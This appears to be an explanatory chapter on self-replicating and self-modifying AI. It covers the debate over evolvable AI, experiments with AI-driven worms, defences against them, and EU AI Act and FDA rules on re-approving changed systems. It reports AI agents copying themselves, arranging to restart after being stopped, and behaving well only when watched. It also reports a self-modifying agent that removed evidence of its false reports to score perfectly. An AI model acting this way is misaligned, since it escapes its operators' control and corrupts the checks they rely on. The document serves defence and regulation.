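In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the abstract, available in The Living Library, they warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. Their main recommendation, according to the announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that AI reproduction remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete".

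TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports a call for complete control of AI reproduction, because partial control could make matters worse. The experts compare partial control to an antibiotic that kills most bacteria but leaves the resistant ones to multiply. An imperfect limit on reproduction would similarly favour systems that get around it. Something like this happened in Avida, where programs evolved to pass the test meant to remove fast copiers. But the process requires systems that escape the limit to make copies that inherit whatever let them escape, so an imperfect limit on an agent that cannot copy itself does not start it.

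The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July with *Domesticated, not feral*. His central argument, which he had already made in May in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), is that evolution alone does not make AI selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. At present, people set the benchmarks and decide which versions to develop. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry therefore calls the process domesticated evolution, like the breeding of dogs.

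Müller and colleagues published a rejoinder on 2 July, and Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered it. They differ on four points.

Müller and colleagues argue that breeders can go wrong too, because they can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But programs in Avida evolved to do something close to behaving well only when watched, which bred dogs do not usually do. The limits of testing also support Müller and colleagues, since a system that passes 300 trials in a row could still have a failure rate of 1%.

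Müller and colleagues expect that deceptive AI systems could gain influence over people and, through it, the ability to copy themselves. Boudry objects that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future copies do not depend on whether it succeeds. This objection is good for a model that stays fixed, but weaker for a self-modifying system, in which a misleading record can decide whether a version survives. Without needing a wish to survive, one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by removing the evidence of its false reports.

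In their rejoinder, Müller and colleagues argue that the threat is close, citing the 2025 Fudan study for self-replication without explicit prompting and Air and colleagues for unauthorised self-copying. Both descriptions need qualification. The Fudan claim is based on the upgrade case, and the Palisade agents followed an instruction to break in and copy themselves. Müller and colleagues concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but they see it as a capability that could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

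Müller and colleagues want governments to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of more harmful fossil fuels. How much harm it does depends on the measure. A ban only on releasing self-replicating agents, which Müller and colleagues propose and Boudry supports, would give up few of AI's benefits.

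The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing and the reliability of human control, so evidence could shift it. Müller and colleagues' case would become stronger if:

- a replicator persisted outside human control and an inherited change spread because its carriers left more copies;
- later generations of a replicator spread better than the original while using the same model;
- agents doing ordinary work began to copy themselves without an instruction, a threat of shutdown or a need for extra capacity.

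Boudry's case would become stronger if:

- long experiments in open, competitive environments kept ending with the replicators dying out or losing abilities;
- unprompted copying stayed absent from ordinary use as models became more capable;
- operators repeatedly tried to stop copying and succeeded, including in systems that could edit their own code.

Researchers could test the crucial step by releasing equal numbers of edited and unedited replicators on an isolated network, replacing the machines as they fill up, and tracking each version's share over hundreds of generations. The three to seven generations observed so far are too few to settle the question.

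### Defences that still work

A replicator run by a language model still has to find a weakness, reach the next machine, gain access and obtain enough computing power. Defenders can make each of these steps harder without predicting what the replicator's code will look like.

The Toronto worm used known flaws, insecure settings and weak passwords, all of which an organisation can find and fix. Repairing the flaw that an ordinary worm exploits is enough to stop it, but an adaptive worm may try another, so staff have to look for every serious weakness on a machine. They also have less time, because an adaptive worm can exploit flaws disclosed after its model was trained. Given published information about three such flaws, the Toronto worm took over machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues suggest that defenders use similar AI agents to find weaknesses first, but this helps only if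 staff then repair what the agents find.

Segmenting a network limits how many machines each copy can reach. In Air and colleagues' experiment, a copy run by Qwen3.6-27B succeeded about a third of the time. If each copy had one attempt at each of two similar machines, it would produce 0.67 new copies on average, which keeps the reproduction number below 1. Repeated attempts would raise that number, which is a reason to block unnecessary connections completely instead of slowing them down. The Toronto network had no internal barriers, so its results do not show how such barriers would have affected the worm.

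**Cancelling credentials.** In one Toronto run, which they left out of their averages, Guan and colleagues accidentally included administrator passwords in the worm's files, and the worm spread rapidly. They then stopped every copy except one that they had overlooked, which used the same passwords to spread through the network again. Staff therefore have to cancel every password and access key that a copy might have obtained, as well as stop the infected programs. They can limit the damage beforehand by giving each machine separate credentials that give access only to what it needs.

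**Limiting access to computing.** Only five of the 33 machines in Toronto represented computers with GPUs. In a real outbreak, disconnecting the GPU machines from the rest of the network would leave most copies without a model to direct them. Staff would have to disconnect all of them, because copies switch to another GPU machine when one becomes unavailable. Staff would also have to block outgoing connections, because the worm may use captured computers elsewhere. Spending limits on cloud accounts prevent a replicator from renting large amounts of computing with stolen keys.

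The computing resources a replicator needs also give staff a chance to detect it. The larger model in Air and colleagues' study takes up about 119 gigabytes, and copying it to a machine that has never run a model should attract attention. Such transfers are common in companies that work with AI, so staff there would need to check them against approved deployments.

Controls at AI companies help less because they do not apply to a model running on a stolen machine. Refusals are also unreliable. In Air and colleagues' tests, one Qwen model refused in 62% of runs at the first step of the chain, none at the second and 78% at the third.

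Speed matters for all of these defences. Guan and colleagues point out that a worm that takes five days to reach half a network gives defenders more time than a traditional worm would. But Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and each replication in their study took 30 to 60 minutes. The Toronto worm was also easy to spot because its makers did not try to hide it. Organisations therefore need automatic alarms and the authority to disconnect machines before an investigation is complete.

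The online shop can apply the same limits to its own agents. Neither agent should be able to rent servers, create accounts or start another copy of itself. Rana and Singh recommend banning autonomous cloud acquisition and unsupervised self-deployment, and using signed versions that the operator can revoke. If an unapproved copy appears, staff should isolate every affected machine at the same time and reinstall them all from clean copies. In two Toronto runs, the agent had arranged for a copy to restart after someone stopped it, so ending the visible process would not have removed the copy.

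## Deciding when a changed system needs a new approval

The online shop can choose its own rules for approving new versions. A company that sells medical software or recruitment tools has less freedom, because the law determines which changes need a new approval. Legislators wrote these laws mainly for products that people update, so the laws are harder to apply to a product that updates itself.

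*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches nine kinds of agent to the European laws that apply to them. A customer-service agent that pays refunds has to meet rules on transparency and personal data, but it counts as high-risk only if it becomes part of credit or insurance decisions.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. These requirements include rules on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Before release, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines as the process of demonstrating that the system meets the requirements.

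A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it does at least one of the following:

- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements;
- it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, traces the idea to EU product-safety law. Under the European Commission's guide to that law, a modification is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk. The provider does not have to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

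Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. CERRE imagines a retailer with a system approved for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications, lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or receives a new underlying model from the vendor, though each of these changes could affect who gets an interview.

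A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same applies to a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the refund agent began deciding which shoppers could pay in instalments, it might be assessing creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use, even though nobody at the shop had chosen that purpose. CERRE considers the current rule poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

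### Changes determined in advance

The Act exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after release. According to *Recital 128*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, changes to such a system's algorithm and performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them during the conformity assessment. The provider must also describe them in the technical documentation.

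A statement that "the agent may improve its own workflow" would probably not be enough for the exemption, because it does not determine what the changes will be, and the provider cannot have assessed a workflow that did not yet exist. A schedule for retraining the weights on one type of data, with fixed limits on accuracy, fits much better. The recital also describes learning as adapting how a system carries out its functions, which does not obviously include acquiring new functions.

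Even a planned change to one system can make another perform worse. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate after surgery. The second uses the first one's risk scores to set its alarm thresholds. A planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system's developers validated it on the old scores, so it may now perform worse. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

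Article 15 places two further duties on providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. They must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and they must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. The refund agent had such a loop, because it learned from high ratings that its unearned refunds had produced.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to follow a written plan for post-market monitoring. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still complies. Measurements of drift would be natural evidence for this check, but the Act sets no numerical limit on how much a system's behaviour may change.

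### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
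| High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The articles on repeating a conformity assessment and on post-market monitoring are outside those sections, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But they probably have little practical effect until the postponed sections apply, because those sections set out which systems are high-risk and what requirements they must meet. Other laws, including the EU's rules on medical devices, still apply.

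A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start will generally be exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies planning an early launch that a later design change would bring the system under the Act. A self-modifying system might make such a change itself, without anyone planning when. Its provider would need a copy saved when the rules took effect to show whether the design had changed since.

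In June, CERRE reported that the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, but none appear to have come out by early December. Even the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft on 20 November, according to Legal 500. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the draft treats connected agents as a single system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents.

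### How the Act applies to agents

The Act has no legal category for agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal duties depend on its external actions, including whose data it handles and which systems it can change. This suggests that adding a note to an agent's memory and updating its weights raise the same legal question if they have the same effect on its behaviour.

Retraining a system's weights can change its accuracy for particular groups of people, which may affect compliance even if average accuracy rises. It is also the easiest type of change for a provider to plan, because the provider can set the data, method and tests beforehand.

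Nannini and colleagues read the Act's phrase "adaptiveness after deployment" as including memory that builds up in use. Such memory often contains personal data, so privacy law also applies. They conclude that both laws lead to the same design, with limited memory that staff can audit and erase. In practice, erasing memory can conflict with auditing it. If a customer asks the shop to erase a note, the deletion changes the agent and may remove evidence of why its behaviour drifted. The shop could keep a record of when the note appeared and what it affected, without the personal details.

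**Tools.** A new tool can let an agent send money or alter records, and further laws may then apply. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing limits on an agent's permissions outside the language model, much as the shop does by keeping its refund limit in the payment service.

**Emergent drift.** Expected adaptation is hardest to distinguish from substantial modification when no single edit explains a change in behaviour. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance on agents, their use of tools or changes in behaviour while they run. Nannini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

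That conclusion is persuasive for an agent whose provider cannot say which version made a decision, because the provider then cannot show that the assessment still applies. It does not rule out every self-modifying agent, because version hashes, saved copies and regular comparisons can make drift traceable. But tracing a change does not make it lawful, and the provider would still have to decide whether the change was substantial.

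### Change control plans for US medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for changes planned in advance. In December 2022 Congress allowed it to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again, provided it follows the plan. The FDA's final guidance on plans for AI software, published in December 2024, recommends three parts:

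1. **A description of the modifications.** This lists each planned change, the expected effect on performance, whether people or software will carry it out, and whether it will reach every device or only some.
2. **A modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the standard that each change must meet.
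3. **An impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers how the changes interact.

A plan can cover retraining to improve accuracy, support for a new scanner, or better performance for a particular group of patients, but the changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA allows software to make these changes automatically, so a plan can cover systems that learn. Under the guidance, a plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and the manufacturer should not implement a change that fails its test.

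Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules. For most devices, the manufacturer must apply again for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. Changing the plan generally requires a new application too.

Open-ended self-modification fits such a plan badly because the agent invents its changes after the FDA has reviewed the plan's list, so nobody can write specific tests for them in advance. Interactions between changes are also hard to assess. Ten optional changes can be combined in $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways, and an open-ended agent has no final list from which to count combinations. If the agent can also edit its training procedure or tests, it can alter the protocol meant to control it.

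A plan could still cover a narrow form of self-modification, such as an agent that adjusts a few settings within fixed ranges but cannot change its tools or access its tests. This would give the manufacturer less flexibility than most designers of self-modifying agents want.

### An invented example: the recovery agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that asks patients about their symptoms after surgery and tells them how soon to see a doctor. Regulators in the EU and the US have approved it as a medical device. Assume the EU's high-risk rules already apply, and that the company included the same change plan in its European assessment and its FDA application.

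Under the plan, the company retrains the weights once a month on conversations that clinicians have labelled. Each new version must recognise at least 93% of urgent cases, after allowing for sampling error. If a version recognises 95% of 400 urgent test cases, the approximate lower limit of its true rate, with 95% confidence, is

$$0.95 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{400}} \approx 0.932$$

so it narrowly passes. The fixed minimum stops small monthly losses from adding up.

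The agent then makes two changes of its own, and the monthly update follows.

| Change | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| It rewrites its prompt to ask fewer questions | Probably a substantial modification | Outside the plan; probably needs a new application |
| It acquires a tool that charges a deposit for urgent appointments | Probably a substantial modification | Outside the plan; depends on the effect on medical advice |
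| The monthly update changes its weights | Exempt if it follows the plan | Within the plan if it follows the protocol |

The agent edits its prompt to shorten the interview because patients often abandon it. The edit removes a question about fever, which can be a sign of infection. The plan does not mention prompts, and the omission could reduce accuracy, so both regimes would probably require a new approval. If the agent had only reworded its greeting, neither would normally require one. Changes between these two, such as asking the same questions in a different order, are harder to classify, and the company would have to test them first.

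The payment tool lets the agent charge patients a deposit, a new function that the European assessment did not foresee. It creates risks for security and human oversight, and patients who cannot afford the deposit may delay treatment. Under European rules, a change that affects compliance is substantial even if the agent's medical purpose stays the same. Whether the change needs a new approval in the United States is less certain, because US law generally does not treat billing software as a medical device. The company would still have to consider whether charging a deposit makes the medical advice less safe or effective.

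The update to the agent's weights needs no new approval if it uses the planned data and passes the planned test. If the agent instead trained itself on patients' ratings, the update would fall outside the plan. Even an otherwise exempt update might need a new assessment because of the earlier prompt change. If the company ran the test with the original prompt, the result would not apply to the shorter interview that patients now receive.

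### A trigger list for re-approval

CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the substantial-modification rules, but suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or gave input to the paper's series, and they would benefit from a narrow reading of the rules, but the suggested check is useful regardless.

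The list below combines the legal tests with measured drift. The numbers are examples, since neither regime sets general limits of this kind. An operator should choose stricter limits where errors could cause serious harm. The limit on drift has to allow for chance, because two runs of an unchanged agent can differ by more than 5%, as Li and Zhu's runs did.

**Suspend the change and seek a new approval if:**

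1. The system gains a new purpose, serves a new group of people or starts to influence decisions in a high-risk area.
2. It gains a new kind of external action, such as making payments, or access to a new kind of sensitive data.
3. A change weakens a safeguard or human oversight, or alters the fitness measure, the approval tests or the rules for self-modification.
4. A change outside the approved plan could affect safety, accuracy, security or another legal requirement.
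5. A planned change fails its test, or someone wants to alter the plan or its pass mark.
6. The system breaks an absolute rule, even once.
7. Its outcomes differ from the audited version's by more than 5 percentage points beyond the disagreement between two runs of the audited version, or by more than 2 points in a group that needs special protection.
8. It fails more than 4% of the tasks that the audited version handled, after allowing for chance, whatever its total score.
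9. Staff cannot identify the running version or trace how it came to differ from the audited one.

**Reassess within a week, and restrict the system meanwhile if harm is possible, if:**

10. A monitoring alarm goes off and staff cannot explain it.
11. A vendor replaces the underlying model, or a connected system changes the data it supplies.
12. The system has adopted 50 changes, or six months have passed, since the last full comparison with the audited version.

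**Record the change without a new approval if:**

13. It stays within the approved plan, passes the planned tests in the exact configuration that will run, and meets none of the conditions above.
14. It is outside the plan but has no plausible effect on any legal requirement or on the intended purpose, and a named person has recorded why.
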